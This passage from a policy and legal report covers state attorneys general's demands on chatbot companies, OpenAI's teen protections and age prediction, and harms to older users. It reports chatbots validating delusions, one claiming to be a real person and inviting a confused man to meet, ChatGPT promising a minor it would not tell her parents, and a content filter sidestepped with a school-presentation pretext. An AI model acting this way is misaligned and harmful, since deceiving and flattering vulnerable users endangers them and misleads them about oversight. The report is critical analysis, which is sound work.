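On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the same 13 companies, this time addressing their legal representatives instead of their chief executives. Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and West Virginia led the group, according to the Hartford Business Journal. The copy published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025) has signatures from 38 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Thirty-four of these offices had also signed the August letter. California had signed in August but did not sign again, and neither did Tennessee, which had helped lead the August letter.

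The group that wrote in December had only 38 states, contrary to a common account of the June 2026 investigation. Harvey (2026), for example, writes in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that "the same 42-state coalition" had written in December.

The attorneys general had widened their concern from children to users of all ages. They wrote that developers who give too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can end up with a sycophantic chatbot that validates doubts, fuels anger and urges impulsive actions. Their source was a post OpenAI published in May 2025, so it is difficult for the company to argue that it did not know about the risk.

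Their other term, "delusional output", is less useful. They defined it as any output that is false or likely to mislead the user, including output in which the chatbot presents itself as human. Read literally, this covers both telling a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him and getting the date of a battle wrong. No company could promise to eliminate both, and a court would probably want a narrower definition.

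The letter refers to six deaths:

- a 76-year-old from New Jersey, after conversations with a Meta chatbot
- a 35-year-old from Florida
- a 56-year-old man from Connecticut and his 83-year-old mother, in a murder-suicide in which ChatGPT allegedly played a role
- a 14-year-old from Florida, whose family's case is against Character.AI
- a 16-year-old from California

The letter also mentions domestic violence, poisoning, hospital stays for psychosis and other "delusional spirals". Its evidence is mostly press reports, along with a court order and a medical case report. The attorneys general wrote that reports had "implicated" chatbots in these events, which is as much as such sources can support, but elsewhere they stated without qualification that generative AI had caused serious harm.

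The letter contains little about older people. It names the elderly as a vulnerable group, but its only identifiable examples are the 76-year-old and the 83-year-old. Special protections for older users would not have helped the 83-year-old, because she was the victim of violence by her son, who at 56 would not have qualified for them.

The attorneys general described the harm to people in distress more fully, saying that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions or assured users that they had none. One told a user, "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'". This is false, because people can doubt their sanity and still be ill, but someone who badly wants reassurance may believe it. The attorneys general added that people with no earlier vulnerability had also been harmed.

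The list of incidents involving children is long. Chatbots with adult personas had romantic relationships and simulated sex with children and told them to hide it from their parents. One, posing as a 21-year-old, tried to convince a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for a sexual encounter, and others treated sex between adults and children as normal. Chatbots told children that they had no friends, encouraged eating disorders and drug and alcohol use, and claimed to be real people who felt abandoned. They also supported robbery and a factory shooting, and threatened adults who tried to separate them from a child. One told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from their parents.

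Eight of those ten items cite a single report on Character.AI by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action. They are therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT, which has a different design and mostly different uses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of ChatGPT would have been more relevant, but the attorneys general did not cite it. They also wrote that many of their offices had received similar complaints. Those complaints are not public and could be much better or much worse evidence.

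The attorneys general wrote in the letter that 72% of teenagers had interacted with an AI chatbot. They may have described the statistic too broadly, because it matches Common Sense Media's figure for AI companions, a narrower category.

### The sixteen safeguards

The attorneys general asked every company to confirm by 16 January 2026 that it would commit to 16 changes. The companies had 38 days to agree to them, and the letter set no date for finishing the work. In the letter's order, each company was to:

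1. Write policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, and train the people who rate the model's replies to follow them.
2. Test models for harmful outputs of this kind before release.
3. Recall a product if the company cannot stop dangerous outputs.
4. Keep a warning about harmful outputs permanently on the screen where people type.
5. Adopt policies against "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users.
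6. Separate decisions about safety from the pursuit of revenue.
7. Name the executives responsible, and make safety results part of how the company judges its staff and leaders.
8. Allow independent audits that regulators can review, assess the effects on children regularly, and let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish without permission.
9. Log incidents publicly, publish response times (such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs), disclose the resulting changes to training, and publish complaint statistics.
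10. Tell users promptly if they have received a potentially harmful output.
11. Report publicly on training datasets and on areas where models could be biased, sycophantic or delusional.
12. Commit to releasing safety test results before launching a model.
13. Give users working complaint channels, and protect employees and contractors who raise concerns.
14. Prevent unlawful outputs to children's accounts that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents.
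15. Publish a protocol on whether and when the company will report conversations about illegal drugs, threats of violence or self-harm to mental health professionals, police or parents.
16. Adapt conversations to the user's age, so that young children do not see the same violent and sexual material as adults.

The public would probably learn the most from the eighth and twelfth demands. Outside researchers would no longer have to pose as 13-year-olds after a launch to find out how a model behaves, and parents would not have to rely on scores a company gave itself. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can also carry out a recall by switching everyone to an older model, without collecting anything from customers.

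Notifying users is harder. Software that can reliably recognise a harmful reply can usually block it, so notices would mostly cover harmful replies that the company discovered later. Some users would also get warnings about harmless conversations, which might teach them to ignore the notices.

A company could comply with the fifteenth demand by publishing a protocol under which it never contacts anyone. That would let it protect the privacy of teenagers who would stop confiding in a chatbot that might call the police. But a parent could easily read the demand as requiring an alert.

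None of the 16 mentions older users. Older people would benefit from general measures such as testing and warnings, but the attorneys general did not ask the companies to study how their products affect them or to design anything for them. If a state later argues that OpenAI ignored a specific warning about seniors, this letter will not help its case much.

### The legal warning and the replies

The attorneys general said the companies might already be breaking the law. They cited duties to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. Some states also have laws on children's use of online services. Maryland, for example, bars companies from encouraging children to act against their own interests.

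The attorneys general wrote that many states make it a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce someone into suicide, and that developers "may be held accountable for the outputs of their GenAI products". They added that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal.

The criminal theory looks the weakest. The crimes involved generally require a guilty state of mind. Because software cannot be tried, prosecutors would have to prove that state of mind in a person or a company. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, one of the cases the attorneys general cited, a young woman was prosecuted for her own messages to her boyfriend. A jury would find it harder to convict a developer who never saw the conversation and had tried, imperfectly, to prevent it. Consumer protection claims avoid much of this difficulty. The letter may also help the states with those claims, because a company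 that received a written warning will find it harder to argue that a later violation was not wilful.

The attorneys general asked for replies by email to staff lawyers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and for dates when each company could meet them, so a company could answer in full without the public knowing. Some changes were public. Character.AI had announced in October that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats, and in December OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. The defence lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government presented such changes as preparation for possible investigations. The changes could equally be responses to families' lawsuits or bad publicity.

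### The federal inquiry and the dispute over state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, began its own inquiry on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) explains that the orders let the agency study an industry without bringing a case.

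According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they tell parents. Those questions overlap with several of the states' December demands. But the FTC asked about chatbots as companions to children and teenagers, and its announcement did not give older users comparable attention. The inquiry also left out Replika, Chai AI and Nomi AI, even though it was a study of companion chatbots. The states sent their December letter three months after the inquiry began.

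Some politicians in Washington wanted to limit what states could do about AI. Congress had rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, the California Attorney General noted, but the idea returned in the autumn. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins Coalition Objecting to Federal Moratorium on State Regulation*, Dave Sunday, who would help lead the December letter, warned that the provision would also take away states' power to act against people who use AI to cause harm. Florida and Kentucky did not sign, though both sued chatbot companies the following year.

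President Trump then turned to an executive order. Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site, presented the December letter as the states' response to it. The order may have affected the timing, but the attorneys general must have started work earlier, because their footnotes show that they consulted web pages in early and mid-October.

Soon after writing to OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta backed a bill to keep companion chatbots from children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable of" various harms, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. One of those harms was validating a child at the expense of facts or the child's safety, which comes close to a legal definition of sycophancy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different bill, which requires providers of companion chatbots to warn users that the chatbots are artificial and to have safety protocols for suicide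 risk.

A federal limit on state AI laws could block measures like these. Depending on its wording, it might also block lawsuits under general consumer protection laws, which are not specific to AI. Most of the legal duties in the December letter come from general laws of this kind, which gave the states some protection. An exception for child safety could preserve rules for minors, but any AI law written for older people could still be blocked.

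## September 2025 to June 2026: OpenAI's protections for users under 18

OpenAI began adding protections for teenagers more than two months before the attorneys general sent their December demands. It launched parental controls in September 2025, published rules in December for how its models should treat minors, and in January 2026 began using software to estimate which users were under 18. OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that when its principles conflict, "we prioritize teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom". OpenAI has revised its help pages since the subpoena arrived, so a few details of the protections as of 12 June are uncertain.

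### Parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Either a parent or guardian or the teenager can send an invitation to link accounts, and the controls start only when the other person accepts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), linking automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, "extreme beauty ideals" and sexual, romantic or violent role-play in the teenager's chats. Only the parent or guardian can turn this filter off.

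From their own account, the parent can also:

- set quiet hours when ChatGPT will not work
- turn off voice conversations
- turn off memory, so that ChatGPT does not save or use details from earlier chats
- remove the ability to create and edit images
- keep the teenager's conversations out of the training of future models

Two OpenAI pages give different defaults for the last setting. *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from August 2026, says it is off, so OpenAI does not train on a linked teenager's chats unless the parent allows it. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, from November, says it is on. Either OpenAI changed the default or one of the pages is wrong. A parent who read only the August page could be mistaken about whether OpenAI trains on their child's chats, and an attorney general could investigate that without having to prove that a chatbot harmed anyone.

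Parents cannot read the conversations and hear about them only through safety alerts. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small trained team reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The alert describes the type of concern and links to sources of help, but includes no transcript. At launch, OpenAI was still working out when to call the police or emergency services, for example if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. In December, the attorneys general asked for a published protocol on much the same question.

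When the subpoena arrived, OpenAI had announced alerts only for self-harm. A month later, it added alerts for accounts banned over violence, according to a note dated 13 July 2026 on *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish version of its launch post.

Human review should reduce false alarms, but it may not scale well. Assuming OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week also holds for teenagers, reviewers would receive about 1,500 real cases a week for every million linked accounts, plus the false alarms. With twenty million linked accounts, they would receive 30,000 real cases a week, or about three a minute around the clock. OpenAI's launch post and help pages don't say how many families have linked accounts. That number matters more than any single setting, because parents can receive alerts only if their account is linked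 to their teenager's.

### How a teenager can leave

Either person can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer change settings or receive alerts. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reported on launch day that teenagers would be able to turn the controls off. This is true but makes the arrangement sound weaker than it is, because the parent finds out. A teenager who could never unlink might also refuse to link at all, and some have good reasons to keep a parent at a distance.

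Workarounds that would not alert the parent are a bigger problem. Experts told Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, that a child could open a new account with a different email address, use ChatGPT without logging in, or word requests to get around the restrictions. Kentucky made a similar complaint about Character.AI's parental tool.

One of those experts, Cherkin, also objected that the controls put the burden on parents when the company should be building a safer product. In OpenAI's launch post, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called the controls "a good starting point" that works best alongside family rules and regular conversations. Many families don't have those conversations, judging by Common Sense Media's June 2026 survey.

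OpenAI said it had also worked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware on its approach. It could cite this work as evidence of good faith if a state later called the controls inadequate, although the work does not mean that either office approved them.

### Tests of the alerts and filters

Much of the outside testing comes from companies that sell monitoring software to parents. They gain customers if OpenAI's free controls look poor.

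One of them, BrightCanary, created an account for a fictional 13-year-old, turned on parental notifications and spent several weeks trying to trigger them with messages that included explicit statements of suicidal intent. In BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, the tester concluded that the alerts had failed. In its *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls*, the writer was still waiting for an alert after more than 48 hours. Movieguide, a family film-review site and a weaker source, reported that alerts did not always come and sometimes took up to 24 hours.

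AirDroid, another vendor, got a much better result in June 2026, the month of the subpoena. In its test, alerts reached the parent's account and email within two minutes. This result doesn't help AirDroid sell its products, so it deserves some extra weight. OpenAI may have improved the system between the tests, or the detection may be inconsistent. Two minutes is also surprisingly fast given OpenAI's description of the process. In August, a company spokesperson said that a trained person reviewed every alert before it was sent and that OpenAI aimed to do this in under an hour, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*.

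None of these tests can establish how often the alerts fail. Ten prompt alerts from ten separate accounts would not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that the system misses one case in four. A useful test would need hundreds of accounts with realistic histories. The histories matter because a real teenager's distress probably builds up over weeks of chats about other things, and a reviewer may suspect that a new account that opens with a blunt statement is a test.

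AirDroid also tested the content filter. ChatGPT redirected the tester's requests for graphic violence, romantic role-play and similar material. But when the tester asked about extreme beauty ideals and said it was for a health class presentation, ChatGPT gave a detailed, unrestricted answer. This is hard to fix because some pupils do give presentations on body image. OpenAI had acknowledged at launch that people could get past the safeguards if they tried.

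A state might be most interested in what ChatGPT said about notifying parents. When BrightCanary's tester, posing as a 13-year-old, asked whether it would notify her parents, it repeatedly gave assurances such as "I will NOT tell your parents". Only after a lot of prodding did it give a rough account of the real policy. A separate system sends the alerts, so the model may have had no information about them, but a 13-year-old would not know that and might confide in it because of that promise. One tester's conversation does not establish a pattern, but if others could reproduce it, a state could argue that OpenAI's product misled a minor about who would learn of her distress.

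### How age prediction works

Age prediction is meant to cover users whose families have not set up parental controls. OpenAI began using it on consumer accounts on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It considers how long the account has existed, what times of day the person is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the person gave. It can overrule the stated age, which matters because a child who wants the adult version has a reason to lie. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. The "patterns of use" in the January list may already have included topics, though few readers would have inferred that.

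If the software classifies an account as a minor's, ChatGPT reduces much the same content as it does for a teenager with a linked account, and also reduces depictions of self-harm and content that promotes unhealthy dieting or body shaming. The person can still use ChatGPT. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it applies the teenage settings by default.

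An adult who is restricted by mistake can appeal through Persona, an outside age-verification company. The January post described verification by selfie. The later help page lists a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the person is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting the person's age.

The software distinguishes only between users under 18 and adults, so a 13-year-old gets the same default settings as a 17-year-old. This only partly meets the attorneys general's December demand for conversations adapted to the user's age. A ten-year-old who lied about their age to get an account would at best get those same settings.

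### How many people the software misplaces

OpenAI's January announcement contained no error rates. The only figure to emerge came from the Wall Street Journal's reporting on "adult mode", a planned version of ChatGPT that would write erotica for adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relayed the Journal's report, OpenAI's system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. About 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would be classified as adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

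The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan in January, partly because minors would inevitably find ways to access it. In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely. With adult mode running, a child mistaken for an adult would have gained access to erotica as well as losing the teenage safeguards.

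The 12% figure describes the system "at one point", and neither source explains which accounts OpenAI tested or how it knew their owners' real ages. If the test included teenagers who had given their age honestly, who are protected anyway, the miss rate among those who lied would be higher than 12%. Still, before age prediction, ChatGPT gave adult settings to practically every minor who claimed to be an adult, so catching even half of them would be a large improvement.

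No figure has been reported for the opposite error, in which the software mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been stuck with teenage settings, but not how many. The following example therefore assumes a rate.

A hypothetical group of one million users would include 125,000 minors, assuming the same share as 100 million teenagers among the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had in October 2025. At the reported 12% miss rate, the software would treat 15,000 minors as adults and correctly identify the other 110,000. The table applies three assumed error rates to the 875,000 adults.

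| Assumed share of adults taken for minors | Adults given teenage settings | Adults as a share of everyone with teenage settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17,500 | 14% |
| 5% | 43,750 | 28% |
| 10% | 87,500 | 44% |

Adults outnumber minors seven to one in this example, so misclassifying even 2% of adults affects more people than misclassifying 12% of minors. With 800 million users and the error rate in the 5% row, 35 million adults would have teenage settings and 12 million minors would not.

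Age-prediction software typically gives each account a score, and the company chooses the score above which it treats the user as a minor. A lower cut-off catches more minors but also wrongly treats more adults as minors, so OpenAI can reduce both errors at once only with better signals.

The appeal process is also more likely to correct errors that affect adults. An adult who runs into a refusal has a reason to prove their age, and if half of the misplaced adults in the 5% row did so, 21,875 would remain misplaced. But a 15-year-old with adult settings is unlikely to report the mistake, so the 15,000 misplaced minors would keep those settings unless the software changed its estimate or a parent noticed.

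A wrong age estimate may remove the controls a parent has set up. According to OpenAI's help page, by August 2026 ChatGPT removed parental controls, including quiet hours, and stopped alerts when it identified a linked teenager as 18 or older. The parent received a notice, but only the account holder could start the age check that would correct a mistake. The parent would therefore need the cooperation of a teenager who might not want the controls back.

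### The privacy objection

Biometric Update, a trade publication on identity technology, argued that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages from their behaviour gathers ever more data about how people use ChatGPT, supposedly to protect young people but also to improve OpenAI's models. TestingCatalog, a site that follows new software features, found that some early users supported stronger safeguards while others complained about wrong guesses, inferences from behaviour and sensitive selfie data.

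OpenAI's response mostly addresses the age checks. It says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Users can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage settings without verifying their age. They can also email the company to object to its use of their data for age prediction.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that OpenAI will archive passports. If Persona keeps to the seven days, a breach would expose about a week's uploads, which is bad but limited. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about behaviour. The only ways to stop OpenAI from estimating your age are to send an email or to show your face or an identity document to another company, and OpenAI does not offer that check to every account. Someone who dislikes both can accept the teenage settings, but OpenAI will keep estimating their age.

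Checking everyone's age, the main alternative, would catch more minors but also collect far more documents. In the example above, 875,000 adults would be checked, whereas age prediction with a 5% error rate would inconvenience 43,750. Doing nothing is becoming harder, because laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243 push chatbot companies towards some form of age check, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. Age prediction with an optional check looks less intrusive for adults. Teenagers have less choice, because a check would only confirm that the software was right about them.

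### The under-18 rules in the Model Spec

On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec on how ChatGPT should talk to users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. It should treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults, and be transparent by setting clear expectations.

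The model is to take extra care with:

- self-harm and suicide
- romantic or sexualised role-play
- graphic or explicit content
- dangerous activities and substances
- body image and disordered eating
- requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour

ChatGPT should set firmer limits with teenagers on these subjects, offer safer alternatives and encourage them to seek help offline. If the danger is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

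The announcement came nine days after the attorneys general's December letter and overlapped considerably with the letter's demands about children, but OpenAI probably did not write the rules in response. The American Psychological Association had already reviewed an early draft, and OpenAI said the principles had guided its earlier work on teenagers.

The commitment on offline relationships is the most relevant to sycophancy. In the earlier example of the 15-year-old who is sure that her silent friends hate her, a chatbot following the rules would suggest that she call one of them and would not offer itself as their replacement. But none of the four commitments directly requires it to question her belief. For that, OpenAI relies on the rest of the Model Spec, which still applies to teenagers.

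Publishing the rules makes failures easier to identify, though it does not prove that ChatGPT follows them. For instance, BrightCanary's conversation about telling parents is hard to reconcile with a commitment to set clear expectations. The rules also help only teenagers whom OpenAI has identified as under 18, because ChatGPT follows the adult rules with a minor who is misclassified as an adult.

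These principles were part of a wider OpenAI programme called the Teen Safety Blueprint. In January 2026 the company said the Blueprint and the principles reflected its belief that young people deserve technology that both "expands opportunity and protects their well-being". A state could make little use of that statement in court. OpenAI also says it applies teenage settings whenever it is unsure of someone's age, a claim that a state could test much more easily against the company's records.

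On 29 October 2026, four months after the subpoena, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also added guidance on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want, and dropped much of the detailed advice on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

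*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* still described the under-18 rules as part of the foundation for ChatGPT for Teens, the version for younger users that OpenAI launched in August. It is unclear whether the rules' wording or their rank among OpenAI's other rules changed in October. The rank could matter because a teenager's clear instruction sometimes conflicts with their safety, and the December rules put safety first. The December version is the relevant one for the June subpoena.

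### Advertising

OpenAI does not show advertisements to users it treats as minors. *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, an OpenAI table comparing adults' and teenagers' settings, states that adults may see advertisements on the free plan and the Go subscription plan, but teenagers do not "currently" see them on any plan. The table is undated, so it does not show when the rule began. OpenAI imposed the rule on itself and, by writing "currently", left itself free to drop it.

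The rule removes one reason to keep teenagers talking, because a company that earns money from each advertisement benefits from longer sessions. The families suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations. Teenagers can still be valuable to OpenAI as subscribers or future adult customers.

But because the rule depends on age prediction, minors whom the software mistakes for adults can see advertisements. The rule also gives OpenAI a financial reason to set the cut-off high, since it loses advertising revenue from every free account that moves to the teenage settings. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity gives it a reason to set the cut-off lower. Internal records of how OpenAI chose the cut-off, and of what its staff then knew about the error rates, would be better evidence of its priorities than anything it has published about age prediction.

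## 2025 to mid-2026: risks to older users and the law that protects them

OpenAI's age-prediction software separates people under 18 from adults, so an 85-year-old gets the same default settings as a 30-year-old. The June 2026 subpoena covered documents about seniors as well as minors, and no public document explains why. ConsumerAffairs lists seniors among the people the states are concerned about but gives no reason.

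The public record suggests some possible reasons for the request, though the coalition has not stated them as its own. Older Americans lose billions of dollars a year to online fraud, and criminals can use chatbots to write scam messages. Two of the six people whose deaths the attorneys general mentioned in their December 2025 letter were over 75. New York, California and Florida also allow larger penalties when a company deceives older people. The request may reflect complaints the states have received, or their lawyers may have wanted evidence for those penalties in case they sue.

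There is much less evidence about older users than about teenagers. Of the eight people at the centre of the ChatGPT lawsuits filed from August to November 2025, the oldest was 48. This may be because older people use ChatGPT less, or because their families are less likely to suspect a chatbot when something goes wrong. Some of the best-documented harm to older people came from someone else's use of a chatbot, and preventing that requires different safeguards.

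### Fraud with chatbot-written messages

Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords, bank details or money. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a 2025 test of whether phishing emails written by chatbots would fool older people. Reporters generated several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most persuasive. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, sent several of them to each of 108 volunteers. He and Reuters had recruited the volunteers through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, and anyone who clicked a link reached a page that explained the test.

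About 11% of the volunteers, roughly 12 people, clicked. Two of the emails that drew clicks came from Meta AI, two from xAI's chatbot Grok and one from Anthropic's Claude. Nobody clicked on an email written by ChatGPT, but the researchers did not design the study to compare chatbots, so this is not evidence that ChatGPT is safer.

The study does not show that older people are easier to fool. Its 11% is not directly comparable with the 5.8% that the article quotes from Proofpoint, a security firm whose clients send test scams to their own employees, because Proofpoint counted emails, while Reuters counted people, each of whom had received several emails. If every volunteer received three emails and the 12 who clicked did so once each, the rate per email would be under 4%, lower than the rate for the employees. The study also had no younger volunteers and no emails written by humans. With so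 few clicks, the true share for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. Reuters (2025) also acknowledged that choosing the most persuasive emails may have raised the rate.

The study does show that chatbots can write messages good enough to fool some older people. In an earlier study, Heiding found that university students were as likely to click on phishing emails from ChatGPT as on ones written by people. A chatbot that writes no better than a person can still increase fraud, because it writes quickly, cheaply and in many languages. Three former forced labourers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and compose replies to victims. OpenAI said it works to identify and disrupt such misuse.

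Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI data that Reuters cited, and their phishing complaints rose more than eightfold in a year. The $4.9 billion covers all online fraud, so it can't be used to estimate the losses that chatbots caused.

The victims of these scams may never have used ChatGPT, and the criminal is the person who deceives them. Texas, for example, made it a crime to run financial scams using AI-generated media or phishing messages, but did not make AI companies liable. To hold OpenAI responsible under a consumer protection law, a state would probably have to argue that the company overstated its defences against fraud, or that leaving them weak was an unfair practice.

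### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco on 11 December. The suit was the first to link a chatbot to a homicide. The estate wants damages and an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards.

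Soelberg had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. In them, the chatbot told him he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and said he had a divine purpose. According to Collins and colleagues, it also affirmed his beliefs that a printer was a surveillance device, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents.

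None of the conversations made public mention killing his mother or himself. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history. It also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested he see a mental health professional, which only the full history could confirm. OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the court papers, but did not address the merits of the allegations.

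The estate accepts that Soelberg was already mentally unstable. It says in the complaint that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking and built on it, which suggests that at least some of the ideas were originally his. As in the suicide cases, this makes it harder to prove what the chatbot caused, though its constant agreement may still have made him more dangerous.

The most useful allegation for the states may be about how OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used. The estate alleges that OpenAI instructed the model not to challenge false premises and to stay engaged even when a conversation involved "imminent real-world harm". The estate also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to release the model a day before a Google product. If internal documents confirm this, the evidence would apply to every user of GPT-4o.

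Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit in federal court later in December. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause that suit because it overlapped with the Adams case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that a chatbot might lead a man to harm another person by encouraging his delusions without also causing his suicide, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other. The ruling let the two cases proceed at the same time and did not decide whether either estate was right.

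First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, was one of the two plaintiffs who opposed coordinating the California cases. Coordination brought a pause, which was a particular problem for the estate because it lacked the full chat history. During the pause, the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) barred motions over the exchange of evidence, although the two sides still had to negotiate over existing requests. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

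Adams had never used ChatGPT and, according to her estate, did not know that it was telling her son she was a threat.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, used Meta's chatbot himself. A stroke in 2017 had ended his career, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports the rest of the story, based on the family's account and the chat transcript.

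Wongbandue had been messaging "Big sis Billie" on Facebook, a chatbot that Meta had created to act as an older sister and confidante. He was the first to suggest a visit, and addressed the chatbot as his sister. The chatbot made the conversation romantic, told him it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed meeting that weekend. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied that it was, then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

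On 25 March he set off to catch a train. His wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of it, his wife had hidden his phone, and police officers had told her they could not stop him. He fell in the dark near a car park and died three days later.

This makes the chatbot's influence easier to trace than in most of the lawsuits over suicides. Wongbandue's fall was an accident, but the transcript shows why he was hurrying to a station that night. The chatbot had given him a destination and assured him that someone was waiting there, though in his confused state he might have formed some other odd plan without it.

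His case is weaker evidence about isolation or long-term reliance, because the whole transcript is about a thousand words long, and he lived with his wife and kept in touch with friends in Thailand. It illustrates how quickly a false statement can mislead someone with failing judgement, even when his family is nearby and objecting.

Meta opened the conversation with a notice that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under the character's name, beside a blue check mark that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. By August 2025, New York and Maine had passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. New York requires this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Another opening notice might not have helped Wongbandue, who had already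 had one. His daughter, Julie, thought he would probably have stayed home if the chatbot had not told him it was real.

Meta declined to comment on the death. It removed the rules that had allowed romantic role-play with children but kept those that allowed it with adults and let chatbots give false information, so the change would not have protected a confused 76-year-old man. ChatGPT is a different product, and the case does not show that it would have given him a similar invitation.

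### Wrong advice, reliance and possible benefits

A chatbot that gives equally poor medical advice to users of all ages would probably do more harm to older people because more of them are ill. Bad investment advice would probably harm them more too, because a retired person doesn't have the decades a 35-year-old has to earn back lost savings. Sycophancy could make both problems worse if the chatbot approves of a plan to delay seeing a doctor or to put a pension into one company's shares. These are reasons to expect each mistake to harm older people more, but they are not evidence that chatbots make more mistakes with them.

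Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports one such claim. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. The claim does not depend on his age, so it is evidence about adults in general. He sued in July 2026, a month after the subpoena, so his suit cannot have prompted it.

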